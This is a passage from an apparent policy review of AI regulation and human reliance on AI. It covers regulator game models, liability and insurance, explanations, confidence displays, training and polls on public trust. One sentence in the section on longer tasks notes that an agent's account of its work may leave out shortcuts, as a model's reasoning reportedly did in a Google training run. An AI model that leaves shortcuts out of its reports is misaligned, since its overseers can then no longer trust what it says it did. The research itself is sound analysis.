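Bashir and colleagues take the penalty as given. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, models regulators who can choose whether to enforce the rules. In the model, regulators receive funding when people adopt AI, and enforcement costs them money. Since they get the funding either way, they always do better by not enforcing. Raising the fine for developers makes no difference, because regulators don't impose it.

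The government could reward regulators for each unsafe developer they catch. This gives regulators a reason to enforce the rules while there are many to catch. But when developers respond by complying, the rewards dwindle, regulators relax enforcement and unsafe products return. In some simulations, this cycle never ended.

Users can break the cycle by adopting AI only when the regulator has a good record, because a lax regulator then loses its funding. If full adoption brings in funding of 4 and enforcement costs 0.5, a regulator of safe developers does better by enforcing when more than one user in eight adopts in this way. If enforcement costs 5, the regulator always does better by not enforcing, unless it receives a further reward. Alalawi and colleagues therefore recommend investing in governments' ability to assess AI and telling the public which regulators are reliable.

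This model fits private certifiers and auditors better than a public authority with a fixed budget, because such an authority doesn't lose money when people avoid AI. It also requires users to know how good a regulator is, and buyers of certified products often don't.

The group also had language models play the game. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) assigned the roles of user, developer and regulator to GPT-4o and Mistral Large, both now old models. In one-round games, GPT-4o became more trusting and more compliant when users' trust could depend on the regulator's record, while Mistral Large became less so. Over ten rounds, compliance among GPT-4o's developers and regulators declined, while Mistral Large's fell and then recovered. Because the result can reverse with the choice of model, such simulations are weak evidence about people, and the theory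 still needs tests with human players.

### Fines and lawsuits in Europe

A company that breaks the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a vendor with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €30 million. If skipping safety work saves the vendor €3 million a year, even the maximum fine will deter it only if it expects at least a 10 per cent chance of being fined each year. For recruitment software, these fines will not be available until the postponed rules apply in December 2027.

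Fines also go to the state, so an applicant who wants compensation has to sue. Under ordinary rules she may have to prove that someone was at fault and that the fault kept her from getting the interview, but the vendor holds most of the evidence. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make this easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a proven fault had affected the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

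The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers software and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their laws into line. The directive applies to death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it will seldom help a job applicant wrongly rejected by software. She might have a claim against the employer if the decision was discriminatory.

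Some European politicians want to try again. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. One difficulty is deciding who should pay when one company trains a model, another builds a product on it and a third uses the product. Recent incidents with AI agents have also raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing, before anyone has bought the system.

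### Proposals in the United States

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, says US courts have applied product liability law inconsistently to software. It adds that the leading developers routinely use contracts to pass liability on to their business customers, although the developers know most about their models and are best placed to prevent harm. Judging by Tsoy's supply chain, a provider that bears none of the cost of accidents has less reason to prevent them.

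The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for states to adopt, would impose strict liability for catastrophes caused by the most advanced models, so a developer would pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. According to the institute's summary, the bill would also void contracts that make others cover the developer's losses. Victims and state attorneys general could sue.

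Members of Congress have made narrower proposals, none of which had become law by early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous. The draft's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it legally easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

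Third parties need this help more than customers do, because they have no contract with the developer, no chance to check the system first and no business to take elsewhere.

Liability can also support other rules that lack force. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a federal plan under which an agency would evaluate models before release but couldn't stop a launch. Developers could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The institute thinks such a plan needs liability for severe harm as a backstop, with no blanket exemption.

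### Cost and innovation

The usual objection to liability is that it discourages useful products. Tsoy's model partly supports this, because strict minimum standards reduce profits, which may slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market. Losing a product that does more harm than good is acceptable, but a rule that costs £3 million to prevent £1 million of harm is not worthwhile. Liability has an advantage over a fixed standard here, but only for harm that victims can prove. A developer that has to pay for such harm will take the precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent, and can skip the rest.

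Uncertainty about the law can also deter investors. An earlier bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, the RISE Act, included a finding that inconsistent liability rules discourage investment, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. The bill offered to protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how they had trained and evaluated their models. The Future of Life Institute also objects to inconsistent law, but wants to resolve it by holding developers liable.

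In terms of the game, the RISE Act would reduce the penalty in exchange for easier checking. That could be a reasonable trade for a lawyer who can look up every case an AI system cites and has a professional duty to do so. It would do little for job applicants, who can't check the software and may not know an employer used it.

### Developers who cannot pay

A company that is held liable for harm can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with £50 million in assets runs a system with a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing £500 million of harm. A safeguard that costs £1 million a year would halve the risk, preventing an average of £2.5 million of harm a year. But the developer can lose no more than its £50 million, so the safeguard would save it an average of only £250,000 a year, too little to give it a financial reason to buy the safeguard.

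Compulsory insurance for the full £500 million could change this. If the insurer bases the premium on the risk, the safeguard cuts the premium by about £2.5 million, which is more than the safeguard costs. If the premium is the same with or without the safeguard, the developer gains nothing from being careful (economists call this moral hazard), and insurance has made the problem worse.

Insurers have a mixed record of making their customers more careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how they can inspect customers, leave them to pay part of each loss and refuse to cover careless ones. But insurers have also charged too little in order to win business, and have encouraged customers to avoid liability by complying only on paper or hiding information. Trout expects insurance to improve safety most where an accident would be catastrophic and hurt people other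 than the product's buyers, since buyers already punish makers of faulty products to some extent.

Trout therefore favours a narrow requirement for a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialised insurer that they own jointly. A developer could not set up its own insurer, because then only its own money would be at stake. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which stands to gain from such a rule, though the company did not fund the research.

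The hardest part would be setting the premium. *Operational Agency* (2026) points to insurance against cyberattacks, which began with broad, expensive policies and developed into specialised ones that require and reward particular security measures. AI insurers could similarly charge less to developers with good safety practices. But cyber insurers could learn from a steady stream of claims, whereas insurers of the most advanced models would have few or no catastrophes to learn from and would have to rely largely on judgement, as auditors of those models already do.

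## Explanations, confidence displays and user training

Fines and insurance give developers a reason to build better software. Other policies are meant to help a personnel manager judge a ranking as she uses it. The software might show her the reasons for each score or a confidence level, and her employer might send her on a training course.

In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Second opinions and prompts that make people think before accepting advice did well. Most kinds of explanation and showing the AI's uncertainty had no clear effect. Some of the negative results concern conditions that nobody would adopt as a policy, such as a harder task or a system that makes a poor first impression, so they are less discouraging than they look. The tally also weights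 large and small effects equally.

| Measure | What the manager sees | How it should expose a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | A chart of the factors behind an applicant's score | A factor contradicts the CV |
| Source link | A link from each statement to a line in the application | The line doesn't support the statement |
| Confidence display | "70 per cent sure" | Wrong answers come with lower figures |
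| Decide-first prompt | The application, with the score hidden until she has given her own | The two scores disagree |
| General warning | A notice that the software makes mistakes | It makes her check more, though the notice is the same for every answer |
| Training | A course before she starts | She knows which cases the software handles badly |

### Why explanations can persuade

*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on a hiring task. The 218 participants saw the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk, each with a suitability score that supposedly came from an algorithm. Three scores were accurate, judging by ratings from a panel of graduate psychology students, and three were 40 per cent too low. Participants then scored each applicant themselves.

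Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five factors, such as work experience and English skills, had raised or lowered the score. When the score was too low, the bars were too low as well. One chart showed an applicant's final grade as a serious weakness, although the grade on the CV was above average. The researchers expected such contradictions to surprise people and alert them to the error.

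Participants found the wrong scores more surprising than the accurate ones, which explained why they trusted the wrong scores less. On average, they moved 27 points away from the wrong scores and 15 points away from the accurate ones. But the charts didn't make the wrong scores more surprising. People who saw a chart stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who didn't, while the charts made little difference when the scores were accurate. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated, and the experiment tested only one kind of chart.

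Hunsicker and colleagues suggest two reasons. People may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that a system is trustworthy. A plausible explanation also makes them feel they understand the system, which may stop them checking it. The charts did make participants feel they understood the algorithm better, but they were no better at spotting its mistakes.

An explanation is evidence for an answer only if it is harder to produce for a wrong answer than for a right one. Language models can write fluent explanations for both. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) reports an experiment with over 200 participants, who trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations nearly as much as correct answers.

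### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An explanation is more useful if the user can check it faster than she could do the task herself. For example, finding the way out of a large maze may take several minutes, but if the software draws its route, anyone can quickly see whether the route goes through a wall. In its guidance for designers, Microsoft calls this a verification-focused explanation.

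In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. Explanations that were hard to follow helped less. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more by being right, which suggests that they weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

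Suppose that checking always reveals a mistake. It is then worth the manager's time if

chance of a mistake × cost of a mistake > cost of checking

If the software misstates an applicant's experience in one summary in 20, and each mistake later wastes an hour of the reviewer's time, checking a summary saves her three minutes on average. She won't spend ten minutes rereading the whole application to save three. But if each statement links to the relevant line of the application and the check takes one minute, it is worth doing.

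Many judgements have no such shortcut. A recruiter can follow a link to check that an applicant worked at a bank for three years, but nothing in the application can confirm that he would be good at the job.

### Links and uncertainty marks in AI search

Source links make checking easier only for people who use them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a spring 2024 experiment in which 4,927 people in the United States saw answers to nine searches, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Everyone saw the same text, taken from Google's AI search, but its presentation differed. One group saw the plain AI answer and another saw it as an ordinary search result. The other four groups saw the AI answer with source links, with coloured marks for uncertainty, with a figure for how many users had found it helpful, or after a short introduction to AI search.

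Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. Li and Aral combined the ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

| Comparison | Difference in trust |
|---|---|
| Source links, against none | +0.09 |
| Some answers with a bad link, against answers whose links were all valid | −0.02 (could be chance) |
| Uncertainty marks, against none | −0.16 |
| Marks for low certainty only, against marks for both high and low | −0.34 |
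| Few users found it helpful, against most users | −0.21 |
| Introduction to AI search, against none | −0.01 (could be chance) |

Links raised trust by about 1.5 per cent of the scale's range, and a bad link made no clear difference. People with links spent about six seconds longer on each answer, but Li and Aral found no evidence that they noticed the bad ones. The test was fairly mild, because only one link in an answer was broken or irrelevant and the text stayed the same. It doesn't show how people would react if every source were invented.

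Links raised trust even in an answer that Google itself had got wrong. The answer, on how governments fight inflation, recommended higher spending and lower taxes, which are measures against deflation, and cited an article about deflation. Readers who trust an answer more because of a link they haven't read will do so whether or not the link supports the answer.

The uncertainty marks were green where other web pages seemed to support a statement, and orange where pages seemed to contradict it or Google had found nothing relevant. Li and Aral report that the marks lowered trust both when people saw the two colours and when they saw only orange. However, if about equal numbers of people saw each version, the reported averages imply that marks in both colours had almost no effect and that the orange-only marks caused nearly all of the fall. No group saw only green marks, so we can't tell from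 this experiment how showing only high confidence affects trust.

People trusted an answer more when it was shown with a high figure for how many users had found it helpful. The figures were random, but people had no way of knowing that. A real rating would be more informative if the raters had checked the answer, but most of them may simply have liked it.

Li and Aral measured trust in whole answers, not whether people believed the true statements and doubted the false ones. The orange marks may therefore have made readers more discerning or only more suspicious. People who saw uncertainty marks spent about five seconds less on each answer, which doesn't suggest careful checking.

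### Confidence that a user can act on

A confidence display can fail because its figures are wrong. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of 50 works, reports that language models rarely express doubt unprompted and tend to be overconfident when asked how sure they are, which makes people rely on them too much. Developers can correct the figures if they know how often the system has been right. If it is right in only 70 of every 100 cases it rates as 90 per cent certain, it should show 70 per cent for those cases.

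*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) reports that even accurate confidence figures have produced mixed results, and that people with AI help usually do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier study in which displaying confidence didn't improve decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI and so couldn't improve on its answers when it was unsure.

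In an invented example, hiring software sorts 100 applications. Its confidence is high for 80 of them, where it is right 95 per cent of the time, and low for the other 20, where it is right half the time.

| What the manager does | Correct out of the 80 confident cases | Correct out of the 20 unsure cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the software every time | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Decides the unsure cases herself and is right half the time | 76 | 10 | 86 |
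| Decides the unsure cases herself and is right 80 per cent of the time | 76 | 16 | 92 |
| Loses faith in the software, decides everything herself and is right 70 per cent of the time in the confident cases and 80 per cent in the unsure ones | 56 | 16 | 72 |

The display is the same in every row. It helps only if she is better than the software at the cases it marks as uncertain, and if those marks don't make her less willing to follow the rest of its advice.

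*The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?* offers a promising solution, combining the uncertainty display with guidance on what people and AI are each good at. The study presents its findings as evidence that teaching users can make up for some of the display's shortcomings and improve the decisions people and AI make together. In hiring, the guidance might warn the manager that the software often misreads foreign qualifications, and remind her that she has hired several people with such qualifications and knows what they are worth. She would then have a reason to take over those cases and leave the rest to the software.

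Software can also express doubt in words. Sunnie Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…" made people less likely to agree with an AI's answers to medical questions and made their own answers more accurate. But *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* describes a study in which hedging reduced acceptance without improving accuracy. Microsoft suggests such phrases to designers but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and should be tested with a product's actual users. Given these conflicting results, advising designers to test is better than requiring every chatbot to hedge.

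### Deciding first

A manager who must score an applicant before seeing the software's score can't simply copy it. Psychologists call this kind of measure cognitive forcing. It also reduces anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. Hunsicker and colleagues think anchoring partly explains why their participants' ratings stayed too close to the wrong scores.

In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three forms of cognitive forcing. Some people had to decide before they saw the AI's advice, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited most. If an employer lets staff turn these features off, the people who most need them may therefore be the first to do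 so.

The prompt has two drawbacks. People may cling to their first answer when the advice is right, so the prompt suits tasks where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a correct one. It also takes time. If the manager spends five minutes scoring each of 900 applications, she needs 75 hours, and the software has saved her very little work. Scoring a random tenth of them first would take seven and a half hours and show her how often she and the software disagree, and on what kinds of applicant. It would not prevent mistakes in the other nine tenths.

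### Warnings

Many chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested whether a stronger warning helps. At Paderborn University and online, 131 people sorted 216 images, first alone and later with advice that supposedly came from an AI. Some sorted abstract shapes by rules they had to work out, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The accuracy of the advice started at about 90 per cent, fell in steps to 45 per cent and then returned to 90.

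The researchers told everyone that the AI was good at the task but could make errors. They also told one group to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice, and told them that human intuition was a useful guide to possible errors.

Peters and Scharlau used *d*′ to measure how well people told the two kinds of image apart. The AI's advice raised *d*′ by an average of 0.89 in the group without the extra instruction and 0.85 in the sceptical group, a difference small enough to be chance. But the instruction probably did reduce the benefit of correct advice, from which the sceptical group gained about 0.13 less. Wrong advice harmed the sceptical group slightly less, but that difference could easily have been chance.

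The result also varied between versions of the experiment, as the instruction seemed to help people who sorted shapes in the laboratory but hinder those who sorted them online. Because all the participants knew that the AI could err, the study can't show whether a warning is better than no warning.

Still, general warnings probably do little, because the same message accompanies right and wrong answers and so doesn't help users tell them apart. A notice that appears only when an application includes a foreign qualification could do more, if the software makes more mistakes on those applications.

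### AI literacy training

Training is the only measure in this group that the EU made a general duty. Article 4 of the AI Act, which took effect in February 2025, required companies that provide or use AI to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy" (the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks). The EU has since weakened this duty in a wider simplification of the Act that received final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Muñoz-Gallego reports in *Artículo 4 del Reglamento Europeo de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) that no course or certificate guarantees compliance by itself.

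That clarification is sensible, since a certificate may show only that someone attended a course, but it leaves employers unsure what would be enough. A separate part of the Act is more specific. It requires employers to put trained and competent people in charge of overseeing high-risk systems, and it requires the systems to be designed to help those people stay aware of their tendency to rely on AI too much. The EU has postponed these rules for recruitment software.

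There is little evidence that general lessons about AI improve reliance. Li and Aral tested one such lesson, an introduction to AI search that described the technology's strengths and weaknesses in text adapted from Google's account. It had no effect on trust on average, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI and made people with less education more willing to share the answers. The text was very short and mostly favourable, so the result is little evidence of what a good course would do. But it shows that teaching people about AI can make them trust it more without helping them judge particular answers.

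Knowing the subject does not guarantee appropriate reliance either. Raees and Papangelis list domain knowledge among the factors that reduced it in one study. A course is more likely to help if it covers the software staff use. The manager could practise on 50 of the firm's old applications, including some the software got wrong, and find out after each one whether she was right to follow the software. That would teach her where this product fails, though she would need a refresher whenever the vendor changed the model.

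### Rarer errors and longer tasks

Most of these experiments used AI much weaker than today's or only simulated AI. Li and Aral collected Google's answers in January 2024, and Hunsicker and colleagues ran their study in 2022 with made-up scores. The findings about human habits, such as giving credit for links without checking them, probably still hold, because they depend more on the reader than on the model. The size of the effects may have changed, since people have become more familiar with AI and its mistakes are now rarer and harder to spot.

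Rarer mistakes make warnings less informative. Suppose a display flags 80 per cent of wrong answers but also 10 per cent of correct ones.

| | 20 wrong answers in 100 | 1 wrong answer in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 16 | 0.8 |
| Correct answers flagged | 8 | 9.9 |
| **Share of flagged answers that are wrong** | **67 per cent** | **7 per cent** |

The display is equally good at detecting mistakes in both columns. But with the better system, 13 of every 14 flags are false alarms, so users will probably start to ignore them. Checking also becomes less worthwhile. If the software misstates an applicant's experience in one summary in 100 instead of one in 20, a check saves the manager only 36 seconds on average, so even a one-minute check is no longer worth her time. It may still be worthwhile for the applicant, who would lose far more from the mistake than the manager would.

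Under-reliance also becomes more harmful. If the software is right in 99 of 100 decisions and the manager overrules ten of the 100, she is wrong at least nine times. Here, a prompt that encourages her to trust her own judgement may do more harm than good, unless the few errors it helps her catch are very serious.

Work by AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, is harder to check. A manager can score an application before she sees the software's score, but she can't do a week's work herself first if she wants an agent to do it for her. She also can't rely on the agent's account of its work, which may leave out shortcuts, as the model's reasoning did in Google's training run.

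The maze experiments suggest that it is better to ask the agent for something easy to check. An agent that has compared 900 applications could list each applicant it rejected for lacking a qualification, along with the line in the application that led to the rejection. The manager could check 30 of these in half an hour. She would probably notice if the agent had misread one kind of certificate throughout, but she could easily miss a mistake that affected only two or three people.

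## Public opinion and trust in the institutions behind AI

Knowles and Richards (2021) argue in *The Sanction of Authority* that most people are "not users of AI; they are subject to AI". Job applicants ranked by software, for example, can't compare the rankings with the applications as a personnel manager can, and many don't know that software ranked them. Since people can't judge every AI system they meet, they form a view of what the paper calls AI as an institution, meaning the rules for companies that make and use AI and the means of enforcing them. Public trust therefore depends more on what people think of companies, regulators and experts than on what they think of any one product.

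### Opinion in late 2026

Several American pollsters asked about these institutions in autumn 2026. The table draws on Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. It also includes the AP-NORC poll that Labow (2026) describes in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* and the University of Southern California (USC) survey that Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026) present in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI and Data Centers*.

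| Poll | Question (paraphrased) | Answers, in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, US adults, published 30 September | Should AI developers have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down development? | Support 86, oppose 9 |
| | How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | A lot 3, some 21, not so much 29, not at all 45 |
| AP-NORC, 2,140 US adults, 24–28 September | How fast is AI developing in the United States? | Too quickly 64, about right 25, too slowly 8 |
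| | Which party would do a better job of handling AI? | Democrats 23, Republicans 21, neither 39 |
| Navigator, Americans, early October | Do you want more or less regulation of AI? | More 66, less 12 |
| | Which three of these do you most trust to regulate AI? | Independent experts 48, a new federal agency 33, AI companies 21, an international organisation 21, none 17 |
| USC, 2,980 Americans, October | Is the government doing enough to regulate AI? | Too little 76 |
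| | Do you trust these to do what is best for society when developing data centres? | Not at all: big tech companies 71, the national government 59 |

Most people who use AI a lot also want more rules. In Navigator's poll, 62 per cent of frequent users wanted more regulation, and in the USC survey, 73 per cent of daily users said the government was doing too little.

Many Americans want regulation from a government they don't trust. In the USC survey, 78 per cent said the government was doing too little to regulate data centres, and 59 per cent didn't trust it at all on the subject, so at least 37 per cent held both views. People who hold both views may want a regulator that politicians don't control. That would fit Navigator's poll, in which respondents chose independent experts more often than any other option, though fewer than half did so even when each could name three options.

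The size of these majorities depends partly on the question. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards mentioned slower development as a drawback, but many Americans would see that as a benefit, since most think AI is developing too quickly. Other questions produce closer results. In a 2025 survey included in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 41 per cent of Americans said federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27 per cent said it would go too far, and over a third chose "not sure". In an international survey by Ipsos and Google, 58 per cent thought it more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI, while 41 per cent thought it more important to protect industries through regulation.

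British answers also depend on the trade-off presented. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, surveyed 1,928 adults in late 2025. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 89 per cent agreed that AI products should not be rolled out until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down. Yet 38 per cent thought it important to keep up with other countries, even if that meant lighter rules, so some people must have agreed with both statements.

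Trust in governments to regulate AI varies greatly between countries. In spring 2025, Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. On average 54 per cent did, with 81 per cent in Singapore, 39 per cent in Great Britain and 31 per cent in the United States, the lowest figure. That same spring, however, the Pew Research Center found that 44 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively. The change from "responsibly" to "effectively" may explain part of the gap, and so may differences in how the two pollsters find respondents, so a gap of a few points between two polls is weak evidence of a real difference in trust.

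Few respondents will have seen a regulator inspect an AI system, so most were probably judging their government in general. These figures therefore do not show that Singapore regulates AI better than the United States.

### Would regulation raise trust?

In the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 survey, 72 per cent of respondents said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up ten percentage points from the 2022–23 survey. Respondents to the survey *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (2023) also put national laws among the most important measures for increasing trust.

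These answers are predictions about a law that respondents have to imagine, and they probably imagine one that works. A real law may have exemptions, or a regulator with too few staff. Someone who wants AI regulated for another reason, such as protecting jobs, may also say yes to show support for regulation. Everyone answers the same question, so there is no group without the law to compare them with.

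*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of American adults. People who trusted the government were more likely to support regulating AI, and people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. A new law might therefore please mainly people who already trust the government that will enforce it. People who trust neither the companies nor the government have little reason to feel reassured by it.

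Experiments can help show whether regulation makes people trust AI more, but many of them test something else. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg ran a survey experiment in seven countries to find out what kinds of AI regulation people prefer, and found strong support for regulation in general. But people may prefer a rule without trusting AI more once it is adopted. To test the effect on trust, researchers have to tell a random group of people about a rule or regulator and compare their trust in AI with that of people who haven't heard about it.

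Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, used this method to study news about AI. In spring 2024, 1,491 Americans from a nationally representative panel each read three short texts. About half read about advances in AI, and the rest read about other scientific advances in the same fields. After each text, participants rated their trust in the advance on a five-point scale. The last column shows the difference between the two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

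| Field | AI news | Other science news | Trust in the AI advance compared with the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | What the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can do | How babies learn language through rhythm | −0.75 |
| Medicine | An algorithm that detects cervical cancer in images | An mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | −0.23 |
| Relationships | Chatbot companions such as Replika | The brain chemistry of romantic love | −1.22 |

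People trusted the AI advance less in every field, but the paired texts differ in more than whether they involve AI. For example, one pair sets a chatbot companion, a product people might use, against the brain chemistry of love, a fact they might believe. The two medical texts are the best match, since both describe tools against cancer, and they produced by far the smallest gap in trust. Some of the distrust in the other two fields may therefore come from the choice of texts.

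The experiment also had no group that read nothing, so it can't show whether news about AI raises or lowers trust. None of the comparisons tested the effect of a law or a regulator. The experiment casts some doubt on the idea that people distrust AI because they don't understand it. How well people felt they understood the news explained almost none of the gap in medicine, while differences in excitement explained about half. These shares come from a statistical model, since the researchers couldn't assign excitement at random.

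In an experiment reported in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed 340 American patients labels for a fictional smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Only some labels included the fact that a regulator had approved the app. The labels also varied in seven other ways, including the app's accuracy and whether a doctor would check its results. Participants chose between two labels 16 times and rated four more one at a time.

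Regulatory approval, high accuracy, a doctor's oversight and evidence that the app improved on usual care each made patients 14 to 19 per cent more likely to trust it. Details about data privacy and how the company managed safety had less influence.

Encouragingly, patients responded to accuracy as well as to approval. But the researchers varied the two separately, so approval also appeared on labels for less accurate apps. The average effect of approval therefore doesn't show that it helped patients tell good apps from bad ones. The participants had volunteered through a website for health research, so they may trust medical authorities more than most people do.

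People also learn more from the approval of a particular product than from a general law. A patient who reads that a regulator approved her app knows that somebody examined it, while a job applicant who hears of the EU AI Act knows only that the vendor of the hiring software has legal duties.

A law can't reassure people who have never heard of it. Suppose 15 per cent of adults hear about a law, and one in ten of them starts trusting AI as a result. The share of adults who trust AI then rises by 1.5 percentage points. AP-NORC's poll had a margin of error of 2.9 points, and the margin for the difference between two such polls is about 4, so pollsters would probably miss the change. Awareness is quite likely to be low, since respondents to *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* rated even their knowledge of AI as low. The law could still succeed if it made vendors fix their software.

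Knowles and Richards think the public needs to see the regulatory system working, including when it punishes those who break the rules. This seems plausible, but they base it on sociological theory rather than an experiment. A fine shows people that the regulator is working, but also that a company broke the law. The fine may do little further damage to the reputation of an industry whose leaders most Americans already distrust, but it could shock people in a country where they had assumed nothing was wrong.

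### Is low trust a problem?

Some researchers and policymakers see low trust as an obstacle to useful technology. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 84 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 44 per cent of the American public. If the experts are right, distrust could lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose screening finds 80 of every 100 cancers without AI and 90 with it. If 30 per cent of patients refuse to let AI read their scans, then for every 100 cancers, doctors will miss three that they would have found with AI.

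*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a two-wave survey, found that people accepted AI less after the boom than before it, so waiting for people to get used to AI may not be enough.

People who want to raise trust disagree about how to do it. Nikolova and Angrisani suggest that clear communication and measures to build trust could reduce anxiety about technology. Parker, who works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants binding rules that make products safe before companies sell them, and argues that the British government's reluctance to regulate is holding back adoption. As evidence, Parker cites a study in which a large majority of family doctors saw the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier to using AI.

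Bran Knowles, a professor at Lancaster University, has argued in several works that the public has good reasons to distrust AI. *The Sanction of Authority* holds that people are right not to trust AI until regulation makes companies accountable. Knowles, Fledderjohann and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy AI and the Logics of Intersectional Resistance*, describe "strong and legitimate reasons for distrust" and ask why the public should welcome AI throughout society. For example, an applicant from a group that employers have long rejected has reason to doubt software that learned from past hiring decisions, even if it performs well on average.

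*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) argues that even a reliable system can deserve distrust, because technical performance is only one part of trustworthiness. For example, an employer could rely on software that accurately predicts which applicants will accept low pay, but the applicants would be right to distrust it.

Knowles and John Richards, a researcher at IBM, also wrote a policy brief on trusted AI for the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals. Their main warning is that the trustworthiness measures in AI regulations and standards may not increase trust (ACM, 2024). Lancaster University's *Trust and trustworthiness are essential for AI systems* explains that the public often has a different idea of what makes AI trustworthy than technologists and policymakers do. The brief calls for testing whether such measures increase trust, and for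 policymakers to show how they are making industry accountable.

Knowles and Richards (2024, *ACM Techbrief*) write in their abstract that it is important that people actually trust AI, and Knowles has warned that distrust of AI could spread to the schools, hospitals and government agencies that use it. The disagreement is over whether to raise trust before the systems and their regulators have earned it.

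Distrust protects people best when they direct it at the right systems, but some evidence suggests they don't. *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?* (Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,421 people in Germany, Spain, France and the United States about 48 AI systems, some of which the Act bans and others of which it leaves almost unregulated. Participants thought all 48 posed a moderate risk and wanted governments to regulate them, but mostly opposed bans. Lima and colleagues suggest that people may not distinguish between levels of risk. Participants may also have wanted minimum standards for every product, as most people do for food.

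If people can't tell risky systems from safe ones, neither general distrust nor a campaign to raise trust in AI will help them choose. Parker's proposal avoids this problem if the rules keep bad products off the market, since the remaining products would then be safer to trust.

Raising trust too early could also remove a reason for companies and governments to improve. Applicants can't punish a bad vendor by taking their business elsewhere, so they have to act on their distrust through politics. In Navigator's polls, the share of Americans who put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 21 per cent in October 2026. A successful publicity campaign might reduce this political pressure without improving the software.

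### Participation

People affected by AI can help write the rules, but few do. Lima and colleagues describe how the European Commission consulted the public in 2020 before drafting the AI Act. The Commission received 406 responses from citizens, fewer than one for every million people in the EU. When it asked for comments on a more detailed plan later that year, seven citizens replied.

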